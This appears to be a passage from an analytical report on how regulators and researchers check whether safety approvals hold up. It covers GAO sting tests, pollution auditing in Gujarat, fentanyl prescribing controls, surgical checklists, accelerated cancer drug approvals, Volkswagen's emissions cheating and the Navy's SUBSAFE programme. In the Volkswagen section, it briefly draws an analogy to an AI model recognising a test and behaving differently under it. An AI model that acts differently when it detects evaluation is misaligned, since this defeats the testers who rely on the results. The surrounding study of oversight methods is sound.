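In the next test, for GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators bypassed the regulators by forging licences. They used these to buy a category 3 quantity of radioactive material from two vendors, then refused the shipments on delivery. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports that a third order failed because the licence was identified as fraudulent. The NRC agreed that vendors should verify these licences with a regulator and began to write a rule. The draft rule lapsed in March 2024,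 when the NRC's commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision. GAO had recorded no further action as of March 2026, nearly 19 years after it first reported that vendors would accept an altered licence.

### The petrol-powered alarm clock

The US government's Energy Star label marks products that use less energy than their competitors. It is not a safety scheme, but it provides the largest of these samples. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four sham manufacturers and submitted 20 invented products. The programme certified 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

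The programme certified an 18-inch-tall clock radio called "Black Gold", described as running on petrol. Officials said that software handled such applications and flagged only unusual data, so probably nobody had read the description. The programme certified a computer monitor within 30 minutes. The investigators also claimed that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on the list. The programme questioned this figure, but accepted it after the investigators confirmed it by email without supporting evidence.

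Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent tester. The programme followed up on two of these, a fan and a light bulb, and rejected both. It never responded about the third, a string of lights. The fourth was an air cleaner. The sham company's website pictured it as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The air cleaner had to meet a safety limit on ozone. Staff asked whether it met the limit, the investigators said yes by email, and nobody contacted the laboratory. Of the other 16 products, the programme certified 14 and rejected none.

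Of the 17 products that got a decision, two were rejected, and both were among the three that needed outside confirmation. If the requirement made no difference, this would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The air cleaner case shows that the requirement was useful only when somebody contacted the tester.

The invented figures all met Energy Star's criteria, so staff could have compared every form with the standard correctly and still certified every product. The test measured whether staff verified claims, which is a different skill from applying a standard to accurate data.

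Officials defended Energy Star by pointing to checks after certification. The government tested some products bought from shops, and manufacturers tested their competitors' products and reported violations. GAO did not test these controls. It is also reasonable to rely on a supplier's declaration for an efficiency label, because an inefficient refrigerator rarely injures anyone. But the warning on Energy Star's forms about the penalty for lying cited the wrong title of the US Code.

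Energy Star was already planning to require independent testing for most products when GAO published its report, and it introduced the requirement over the following year. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the programme overhauled its standards and certification process after the embarrassing report.

### A fake hip and a fruit net

Journalists have used similar methods on Europe's notified bodies, the organisations that manufacturers choose and pay to assess their medical devices. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), undercover reporters invented a metal-on-metal hip implant, the Changi, based on a real device that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. In *Manufacturers offered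 helping hand with EU approval*, Cohen (2012) describes how the search for a European certificate took the reporters to an office block in Seoul, where an organisation was offering to certify products for patients across Europe.

The journalists concluded that some notified bodies cared more about attracting business than about protecting patients. Their method was suited to showing this, because a body that wants a contract may reveal its attitude in a sales meeting. It was less suited to measuring a false-pass rate, because a body that gives a quotation has not yet reviewed the device. The 14 approaches therefore do not count as 14 attempts to get a certificate.

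In the Implant Files, an international investigation published in 2018, a Dutch journalist described offering notified bodies a supermarket net for mandarin oranges as a mesh to support women's pelvic organs. She got encouraging reactions to the paperwork, but the net never received a certificate, so this too tested willingness to approve more than it tested a completed review. The Dutch public health institute RIVM examined the files of nine real pelvic meshes that doctors had implanted in 2018. It found shortcomings in all nine and concluded that the manufacturers had not properly substantiated the products' safety and performance. These findings are more worrying than the reactions to the net, because the nine meshes had passed an assessment and been implanted in patients.

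Europe has since tightened its rules on how authorities appoint and supervise notified bodies. The European Commission proposed the change in September 2012, a month before the hip story appeared, and the new regulation took full effect in 2021. The stings added to existing pressure for reform. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) notes that concern had been growing for several years.

An applicant who can choose among approvers needs only one of them to say yes. Suppose each of 14 bodies would independently pass a bad device 10% of the time. A manufacturer that could try them one after another would have a 77% chance of getting at least one approval. If it were assigned one body whose decision was final, the chance would be 10%. A regulator can therefore reduce the false-pass rate by preventing applicants from shopping around, without making any reviewer stricter.

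### How much the pass rates can support

| Test, with year of report | Submissions | Passed | What the approver or vendor relied on in the cases that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research review boards, 2009 | 3 | 1 | A false claim of FDA clearance |
| Radioactive material licences, 2007 | 2 | 1 | A faxed certification |
| Radioactive material licences, 2016 | 3 | 1 | Promises made before and during a visit |
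| Sellers of radioactive material, 2022 | 3 | 2 | A forged paper licence |
| Energy Star, 2010 | 20 | 15 | Mostly the applicant's own figures |

With one pass in three attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-pass rate runs from 1% to 91%. Even with Energy Star's 15 passes in 20, it runs from 51% to 91%. These ranges also assume that the investigators picked their targets at random, which they did not. GAO chose the three review boards because they required less initial paperwork than other boards, which probably made approval more likely. In 2007 it picked the two states because they were close to Washington, which has no obvious connection with how strict they were.

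It is unclear whether fake applications are easier or harder to catch than real bad ones. GAO's investigators forged documents and lied when questioned, and most companies with an unsafe product probably do neither. But the investigators were amateurs who gave up when a board asked for technical details. A real manufacturer with a dangerous implant would have engineers, genuine test results and a plausible explanation for any bad results. The Nimrod and Challenger reviewers dealt with contractors like this, who knew far more about the hardware than the reviewers did.

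The tests can still disprove a general claim. If a regulator says that nobody can get a licence without showing a legitimate need, one sham company that gets a licence refutes that. Deciding whether the problem is worth the cost of fixing requires an estimate of how often it happens, which takes a larger sample and an independent check of whether each approval was correct.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

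In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a trial of pollution auditing in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. TÜV SÜD's staff similarly worried about losing work from Vale before the Brumadinho dam collapsed.

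The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. They left about half of them under the old system. For the rest they made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, which removed the plant's control over the money.
- They sent independent engineers back to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements soon afterwards.
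- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that matched the re-checks.

The engineers also took independent readings at plants under the old system. Emissions varied widely and many were well above the legal limit, but the auditors' readings clustered just below it. The independent readings showed no such cluster, and there is no physical reason for emissions to fall just under a legal limit. The auditors were apparently writing down numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

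Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants violated the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys. The true figure was 59%. If every plant they reported was a real violator, they passed 52 of every 59 violators, a false-pass rate of about 88%. On the same assumption, 56% of the plants they passed were violating the limit, compared with 59% of all plants, so a clean audit was almost no evidence of compliance.

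Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully only at the plants in the treatment group, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better-trained or more honest people. They already knew how to measure emissions correctly, and did so when they had less to gain from a false reading and were more likely to be caught.

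The plants then cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions were normally distributed, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to being cleaner than about 58% of plants. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties because the regulator reserved its harshest ones for extreme violations. Average emissions can fall this way while many plants stay above the limit, so the trial is better evidence that honest audits reduce harm than that they produce full compliance.

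The researchers introduced several changes together, so they could not say how much each one contributed. A regulator that adopts only the central pool, without the re-checks, can't count on the 80% improvement, because auditors who no longer depend on a plant for their fee might still invent readings to save time. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

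Two studies without random assignment support the same conclusion. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Competition normally pushes businesses to offer what customers want, and the owner of a polluting car wants a pass. The state limited what garages could charge for the test, so they had little room to compete on price.

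Garages in busy areas may also see newer or better-maintained cars. The researchers adjusted for differences between vehicles, but they had no second reading of each car's exhaust like those the Gujarat engineers took. Better cars are a less plausible explanation for why strict garages lost customers, and the risk of losing customers would pressure a garage to be lenient.

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits that checked global brands' supplier factories for problems such as unsafe conditions and child labour. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

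These are counts of the violations auditors recorded, and the true number in each factory is unknown. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed the problems that a returning auditor found the first time. The finding on training is less open to this objection, unless inexperienced teams happened to get the better factories. It also shows that who pays the auditor is only part of the problem, because even an independent auditor will miss a blocked fire exit if they don't recognise it as one.

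The research review boards only partly fit this pattern. GAO's sham company could choose among all three, but only one approved its device. The two that turned it down gave up a customer, so dependence on fees does not always lead to leniency. They may have valued their reputation more than one contract, or their members may have been alarmed by what they read.

Gujarat's remedy also depends on a measurement that a second person can repeat. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results, so a regulator can investigate if one reports half as much dust as the other. But two reviewers can honestly disagree about whether an experimental implant is too risky. Random assignment and a central fee could still work for these reviewers, and for the outside assessors whom AI companies now choose themselves. However, paying reviewers for agreeing with a re-check might teach them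 to guess what the other reviewer will say. The regulator would do better to re-check the facts behind the judgement, such as whether the animal tests took place and whether the surgeon's licence is real.

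## Follow-up of approved products and procedures in use

A regulator can also check an approval after the product or procedure is in use, because violating a safety constraint often has observable effects. Suppose the town opened its footbridge relying on the contractor's letter. A weak deck sags too far under a crowd, so a surveyor can check whether the letter was right by measuring the sag on market day, without closing the bridge.

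To check whether an approved product or procedure meets its safety constraints in use, a researcher first chooses a measurable sign of violation. She then looks for a record that the approved party did not write, because a contractor who exaggerated to the approver may also exaggerate in his maintenance log. Records kept for another purpose are often the most useful. For example, a pharmacy files an insurance claim to get paid and has little reason to make a doctor's prescribing look safe. Finally, the researcher compares the record with what the approver or the applicant certified. The method works for anything that leaves such records, including AI-enabled medical devices.

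The sign is rarely perfect. If a share *v* of approved bridges are weak, and the sag test flags a weak bridge with probability *a* and a sound one with probability *b*, the share it flags is

*va* + (1 − *v*)*b*.

If 2% of bridges are weak and the test flags all of them plus 10% of the sound ones, it flags 11.8% of bridges, and five in six of the flagged bridges are sound. A researcher who reports 11.8% as the violation rate would overstate it about sixfold. She has to know *a* and *b*, or at least show that no plausible values would change her conclusion.

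### Fast-acting fentanyl

Fentanyl is an opioid painkiller so strong that doctors measure it in millionths of a gram. Some lozenges, tablets and sprays deliver it quickly through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved these products for cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock but still have sudden bouts of severe pain. Patients used to opioids can usually tolerate the dose, but it can stop anyone else's breathing. The safety constraint is therefore that patients must be opioid-tolerant, meaning they have taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for a week or longer.

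In a briefing for its outside advisers, the FDA (2018) described its long struggle with this constraint. In 1997 it refused to approve the first of these products for home use, a lozenge on a stick called Actiq, partly because the company had no adequate plan to prevent accidents and misuse. It approved Actiq a year later with a risk programme. By 2008 it had reports that patients given a similar product for migraine or back pain had died, and that growing numbers of non-tolerant patients were receiving it. The FDA then required all the manufacturers to run a stricter, shared programme, which started in March 2012.

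*Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues, 2013) describes how the new programme worked. Doctors who prescribed to outpatients had to study training material, pass a test and enrol. Pharmacies also had to enrol, and each patient signed an agreement with the doctor. When a pharmacist entered a prescription, a computer system confirmed that the doctor, pharmacy and patient were enrolled, but not that the patient was tolerant. The signed agreement could arrive up to ten working days after the first prescription, and by then the patient could have received three prescriptions. Pergolizzi and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested whether the training led to acceptable prescribing.

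In the original agreement, the doctor declared, "My patient is opioid tolerant." Some doctors complained that this restricted their medical judgement, and in November 2013 the FDA changed the declaration. From then on, doctors declared only that they understood which patients count as tolerant, and no longer attested that the particular patient met this constraint. The FDA called this the programme's most significant modification and said its effect on prescribing was unclear.

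*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (2019), by Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, provides an independent check using 2010 to 2014 claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. For 10,472 patients who had received fast-acting fentanyl, the researchers added up the opioids each had collected in the 90 days before the first fentanyl prescription. Before the programme began, an average of 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. The share dropped by about 6 percentage points when the programme started and then fell by about half a percentage point a month.

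This is some of the better evidence that the programme helped, although growing awareness of opioids' dangers could explain part of the decline. The programme had less effect on compliance with the other condition, that the patient have cancer. Over the five years, 72% of the prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year, and the main analysis found no significant change in that share when the programme began. Total prescribing dropped by 27% at the start, but by about as much for cancer patients as for everyone else. It began to rise again about a year later, coinciding with growing sales of Subsys, a fentanyl spray whose manufacturer reportedly used aggressive sales methods and helped doctors and patients through the programme's requirements.

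The FDA had better access to the facts than any outside researcher. In *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues analysed 4,877 pages obtained from the agency under freedom-of-information law, including the manufacturers' yearly reports and the FDA's replies. The manufacturers had surveyed doctors, pharmacists and patients, monitored for rule-breaking and, when the FDA asked, analysed pharmacy claims.

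| Evidence | Sign of violation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of prescribers, one year in | Doctor believes non-tolerant patients can have the drug | 12% |
| Manufacturers' compliance monitoring, from the two-year report on | Report of a prescription to a non-tolerant patient | None |
| Adverse-event reports, 2016–17 | Event involving a non-tolerant patient | None in 568 |
| Pharmacy claims, four-year report | Too few opioids collected beforehand | 51% of patients |
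| Pharmacy claims by product, five-year report | The same | 35% to 55% of patients |

The claims in the four-year report covered 25,322 patients, of whom 12,916 appeared not to be tolerant. In the same report, the manufacturers stated that their monitoring had found no prescriptions to non-tolerant patients and that they had removed no doctor from the programme. The monitoring relied on sources such as calls to a helpline and reports from the companies and their vendors. A doctor who broke the rule was unlikely to report it, and a patient might not know the rule. The adverse-event reports were no more reliable, since the FDA noted that many lacked detail and that a failure to mention tolerance did not mean doctors were choosing the right patients.

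The surveys relied on doctors' own answers and did not measure prescribing. Most doctors who replied could state the rule, but that does not show how many followed it. Only about 6% of those invited had replied before the survey closed, and each respondent received $125. In the four-year survey, 34% of doctors said they prescribed the drug to opioid-tolerant patients for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, which the rule does not allow. The most common reasons they gave were that it worked and that it worked fast. More training would probably not change the mind of a doctor who knows the rule and disagrees with it.

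The claims figures have weaknesses too. A patient who got morphine in hospital, or paid cash, may look non-tolerant in the records. But the true share of non-tolerant patients would be small only if these errors were very common. Assuming the analysis caught every non-tolerant patient, a true share of 10% would appear as 51% only if the analysis misclassified 46% of the tolerant patients. If it misclassified 20% of them, the true share would still be 39%.

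The exact share of patients who were not opioid-tolerant remains uncertain. For the same four-year report, the FDA's briefing gives "as many as 42%", while Rollman and colleagues give 51%. Both figures are far above the Medicare trend, which implies less than 15% at the end of 2014. Different definitions of tolerance probably explain part of the gap. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any one of five periods, from 7 to 90 days. The manufacturers required at least seven continuous days of a sufficient dose immediately before the prescription. Someone who stopped taking opioids a month earlier could meet the first definition but not the second, and may already have lost their tolerance. The Medicare patients also differed from the rest of the country, since most were under 65 and so probably qualified for Medicare because of disability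 or kidney failure.

The FDA responded to these results mainly by asking for more data. In August 2015 it requested the first claims analysis, which arrived that December. Eleven months later it asked for the same figures for each product. In December 2017 it concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal or most of its objectives, and asked the manufacturers to validate their method for identifying tolerance. In 2019 the commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said publicly that 35% to 55% of patients had not been tolerant, according to Healio (2019).

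FDA approved stricter rules in December 2020. Its *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* explains that doctors now had to document tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and that pharmacies had to check for changes each time they dispensed the drug. A notice to pharmacies from the manufacturers' programme, TIRF REMS (2021), suggested sources such as state prescription databases. For the first time, someone other than the prescriber had to look at evidence about the individual patient before handing over the drug. The rules took full effect on 29 March 2021, according to FDA's *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021* (2021), more than five years after the first claims analysis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Drugmakers to discontinue fentanyl ‘lollipops’* reported that the manufacturers planned to stop selling the whole class by the end of September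 2024, only about three and a half years after the rules took full effect.

The FDA had reasons for caution. By law, a programme of this kind must not unduly burden patients' access to a drug, and the number of patients receiving fast-acting fentanyl had already fallen from about 24,000 in 2010 to 5,000 in 2017. The FDA could not tell how much of that decline came from better prescribing and how much from cancer patients going without the drug. It also did not know whether the non-tolerant patients had been harmed more than others. But uncertainty about harm was a reason to check tolerance at the pharmacy while the studies continued, since according to the drug's label a non-tolerant patient could die at any dose. The briefing nevertheless described the programme as "functioning as intended" operationally, because it trained doctors and pharmacists and informed patients before they used the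 drug.

Warnings alone have not solved the problem elsewhere. *Appropriateness of Prescribing Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl in the Emergency Room* (Punjabi and Ramírez, 2024) sampled 140 patients at a Madrid hospital after a 2018 warning about unapproved uses. Although 78% had cancer, only 33% met the study's criteria for appropriate use before they were admitted.

### Surgical checklists

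The World Health Organization's surgical checklist asks the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each pause, the team confirms points aloud, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. A hospital that adopts the checklist in effect adds a safety constraint that no operation goes ahead until the team has done the checks. Someone, usually a member of the same team, then records that the team did them.

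In 2012 Levy and colleagues compared a Texas children's hospital's surgical checklist records with what happened in its operating rooms. Observers watched 142 operations and noted which of the 13 checks due before the first cut the team carried out. The hospital had recorded 100% compliance, but the observers saw an average of about four checks, and no team completed all 13. AHRQ PSNet's *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, says the researchers blamed the way the hospital had introduced and spread the checklist.

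The observers may have missed some checks, because a nurse can read a wristband silently and an anaesthetist may have asked about allergies ten minutes earlier. But people who know that someone is watching tend to be more careful, so four in 13 could also be too high. Salgado, Barber and Danic tried to reduce this problem by recording the checks with an audio recorder, like an aircraft's black box.

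Other observers found similar gaps. Colorado's hospitals reported that checklists were standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that their use was inconsistent. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) then had trained staff watch 854 operations at ten hospitals and found that compliance fell short, as described in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. AHRQ PSNet's *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors* summarises another study, in which trained observers judged that teams carried out the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases. Teams completed more of the checklist when the surgeon supported it and when they worked well together.

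These studies bear on the mixed evidence about whether the surgical checklist saves lives. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario later required its hospitals to adopt checklists and publish how often they used them. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital started using a checklist. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation.

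Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the teams had probably not really used the checklist. Deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36% in the eight pilot hospitals, while the Ontario results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with falls of at most 20% and 10%. As a rough estimate, if the benefit is proportional to how much of the checklist a team performs, Ontario's teams must have performed at most about 43% as much as the pilot teams to fit the result for deaths, and 28% to fit the result for complications. The Texas teams did about 31% of their checks. If Ontario's teams did similarly few, that alone could explain most of the difference.

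That makes the explanation possible, but nobody watched the Ontario teams, and there are other good explanations. Ontario's surgeons may already have been doing most of the checks, which would leave the checklist little to improve. The pilot gives some support for this, since deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in its four lower-income hospitals but only from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four richer ones, and chance could explain the second change. The pilot's staff also followed patients and looked for complications, while the Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which miss many of them. And the pilot had no comparison group, so its hospitals may have been improving for other reasons, or because they knew they were in a study.

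The checklist's supporters have made the same argument about other disappointing results. PPAHS's *6 Must Do's to Ensure Safety Checklists Work* (2016) quotes a commentary in which William Berry, Alex Haynes and Janaka Lagoo objected that one study seemed to measure performance mainly by whether staff had completed a form. That study had also counted 80% completion as full implementation. The objection is reasonable, but Haynes led the 2009 pilot, and no result could be evidence against the checklist if supporters can attribute every failure to poor use.

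Settling the question would require an independent record of what each team did, as well as its patients' outcomes. A 2012 Dutch hospital study compared outcomes by checklist completion and found lower mortality among patients whose checklists were fully completed, but not among those with partly completed ones. But it relied on the hospital's own records, and a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely both to skip the checklist and to lose the patient. A trial could avoid these problems by randomly choosing which hospitals get help to use the checklist properly, then sending observers to all the hospitals. Ontario's compliance figures show how many teams reported using the checklist, and its death rates show what the policy achieved as hospitals applied it, but neither shows what the checklist would do if teams carried out all of it.

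### Cancer drugs approved on a promise

It can take years to find out whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, because researchers have to wait until enough patients have died to compare survival. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant "accelerated approval" based on an earlier sign, called a surrogate, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails. Patients accept serious side effects from these drugs in return for a benefit, so a drug without one only harms them. The constraint is that the benefit be real, and accelerated approval deliberately postpones verifying it until patients are already taking the drug.

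*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed up these promises. It found 129 accelerated approvals between 2013 and mid-2023, counting each use of a drug against a particular cancer separately. It then examined the 46 granted from 2013 to 2017, which left at least five years for the confirmatory trials. According to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), 63% had become regular approvals, 22% were off the market and 15% still had trials under way after a median of 6.3 years. Only 43% of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit.

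The Hospitalist reports that 29 of the 46 (63%) became regular approvals, 20 of them (43% of the 46) after a trial showed longer survival or better quality of life. The other nine, nearly a third of the conversions, relied on surrogates. A patient who hears that the FDA has fully approved a drug cannot tell which kind of evidence supported the decision. Among all 48 conversions in the wider set of 129, 19 relied on longer survival, 28 on surrogates, and one was granted even though its confirmatory trial had failed.

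Before these conversions, the companies ran trials and the FDA reviewed them. The dispute is over whether the evidence was adequate. The FDA accepts some surrogates as evidence of benefit, while Liu and colleagues wanted evidence that patients lived longer or better. The most common surrogate is progression-free survival, the time before the tumour grows again. A patient may value extra months without new symptoms or another round of chemotherapy. Longer survival can also be hard to demonstrate when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug as soon as their own treatment fails. But a drug can delay a tumour's growth on a scan without helping the patient live longer or feel better, and the patient would then notice only the side effects.

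The confirmatory trials that the FDA required were often not designed to show whether a drug prolongs life. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined these trials for 38 drugs and found that, for 23 of them, every trial used surrogates as its main measure. A company may therefore meet every condition of its approval by showing that a drug shrinks tumours and then that it delays their growth, without showing that patients live longer. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covered a larger sample of 90 approvals. The FDA listed 51 of them as verified, but only 27 of the 90 had evidence of a survival benefit, so at least 24 of the verified approvals lacked it, either because the trials found no benefit or because nobody yet knew whether there was one.

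Liu and colleagues may have overestimated the benefit of the seven approvals with unfinished trials, because they relied on whatever survival and quality-of-life data were already public, OncLive reports. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* found that, of 167 accelerated cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022, 61% had become regular by August 2024, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were still waiting. Unfinished trials are a bad sign, so the approvals still waiting can't be assumed to turn out like the rest. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that drugs with low benefit or safety concerns at the start took longer to gain regular approval, and that those with a high benefit in their confirmatory trials gained it sooner.

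The FDA seems to have become quicker to remove drugs that fail. AACR reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Part of this drop arises because the study ended only about six years after the 2017 approvals, so it could not include withdrawals that took longer. Over the same period, the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years.

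Congress changed the law in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before it gets accelerated approval, and the company must report on the trial's progress every six months. The law also shortened the procedure for withdrawing approvals, and an FDA spokesperson said the agency could now withdraw an approval more quickly when appropriate (HealthDay, 2024). The old procedure was slow if a company resisted. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, but the FDA did not manage to remove it from the market until April 2023.

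Requiring the trial to start early is probably the most useful of these changes. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it, and the company has less reason to hurry. But the law does not require the trial to measure survival or quality of life. Trials under the new rules could produce results sooner and still leave doctors with what Liu, in an interview with RAPS (2024), called "residual uncertainty as to whether a drug works".

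### Volkswagen: the road test

US and European regulators relied on a laboratory test to approve a car's emissions. The car stood with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds, and instruments measured the exhaust. Because every car followed the same pattern, regulators could compare the results fairly, but manufacturers also knew exactly what the test would involve.

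The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. It expected the American versions to be clean because US limits were stricter than Europe's. The university's engineers fitted portable analysers to the exhausts of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, then drove the cars through Californian cities, on motorways and up hills. They published the results in May 2014. Both Volkswagens passed tests in the laboratory of California's air regulator, but on the road they far exceeded the US limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it.

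Volkswagen had programmed the cars to recognise the test from clues such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The car ran its exhaust treatment in full if these matched the test and cut it back otherwise. A regulator could have repeated the approved test a thousand times without a failure. By the formula for clean trials, that would rule out a failure rate above 0.3% at 95% confidence, but only on rollers. On the road, the same cars failed almost continuously. One drive through Los Angeles was more informative than any number of repeats because it changed the conditions that the software checked. A test of an AI model may also have to change the conditions that the model could use to recognise it.

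A road test is less exact than a laboratory test because traffic, hills and weather affect emissions. If the Jetta had exceeded the limit by 20%, the result would have shown little. But traffic cannot explain a fifteenfold excess, and the BMW's results made faulty equipment unlikely. The excess came from software, and Volkswagen had installed essentially the same software in every car of a given type. Testing one Jetta therefore revealed much more about other Jettas than testing one footbridge does about other footbridges, although three cars would normally be far too few to judge a fleet.

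The measurements did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical faults, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 US cars to update their software. California's regulator tested some of the updated cars in 2015 and found that they still emitted far too much on the road. The regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency then told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted to using cheating software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. The university had found the violation with a few cars and a modest grant, but Volkswagen did not admit the cause until regulators used their power to refuse the next approval.

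European officials had less excuse to be surprised by the diesel emissions scandal, because the European Commission's own research centre had published road measurements in 2011 in which diesel cars emitted several times the legal limit. The Commission was already working on a road test when the scandal broke, and the scandal made it politically much harder for governments and manufacturers to delay the test.

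Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. The rule has covered all new cars since September 2019. The route and traffic vary, so software has no fixed pattern to recognise, although the rules still limit conditions such as temperature and altitude. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, which for a diesel car meant 168 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. The EU later cut the multiple to 1.43 and justified the remaining margin by the uncertainty of portable instruments. A car could therefore pass the road test while emitting more than the laboratory limit, but not nearly as much as the Jetta had.

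Since September 2020, EU rules have also required national authorities to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The Commission can run its own tests, order EU-wide recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Manufacturers can still choose which country's authority approves a model, and the approval is valid in every other member state, so they still have a reason to choose a lenient one. But the other countries and the Commission can now test the cars that authority approves.

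## Programmes that require proof before operation

Engineers discovered that the approval of Volkswagen's cars was unsound when the cars were already on the road. Later checks cannot undo the loss of a submarine or a reactor accident, so the US Navy's submarine safety programme and the licensing of new US reactors use hold points. These are stages that work may not pass until somebody has done a named check and the approver has accepted it. The submarine may not leave port, and the reactor may not be loaded with fuel, until every constraint has been verified.

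### SUBSAFE: no record, no certificate

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) presented its best reconstruction to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that this would not delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard, which would mean more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The Navy believes that at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room, that spray short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and that ice then blocked the air pipes the crew needed to empty the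 ballast tanks and surface.

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. The programme covers only whether a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not assess whether the submarine can carry out its mission. For each submarine, the Navy draws a boundary around the structures, systems and components that matter for these two purposes and applies the SUBSAFE rules to everything inside it.

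Inside the boundary, the Navy accepts only "objective quality evidence", which means records made when the work was done and signed by the person who did it, such as weld forms, pressure-test results and approved waivers. According to Sullivan, the Navy has no basis for certifying a submarine without these records, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". A perfect weld with a missing form therefore fails, because without the form an approver could only guess whether the weld was good.

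Three offices must agree before a submarine goes to sea. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule as well as compliance. The technical authority sets the requirements, and only it can waive them. At NASA, by contrast, the manager responsible for having Challenger's boosters ready could waive the constraint on them himself. A safety and quality office runs the audits. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official with the other two present, and any of them can stop the process over a problem until it is resolved. The Navy does this before sea trials and reviews the submarine again before allowing unrestricted operations. Many of the designers and senior managers join the trials, which gives them a personal reason to want the evidence to be right.

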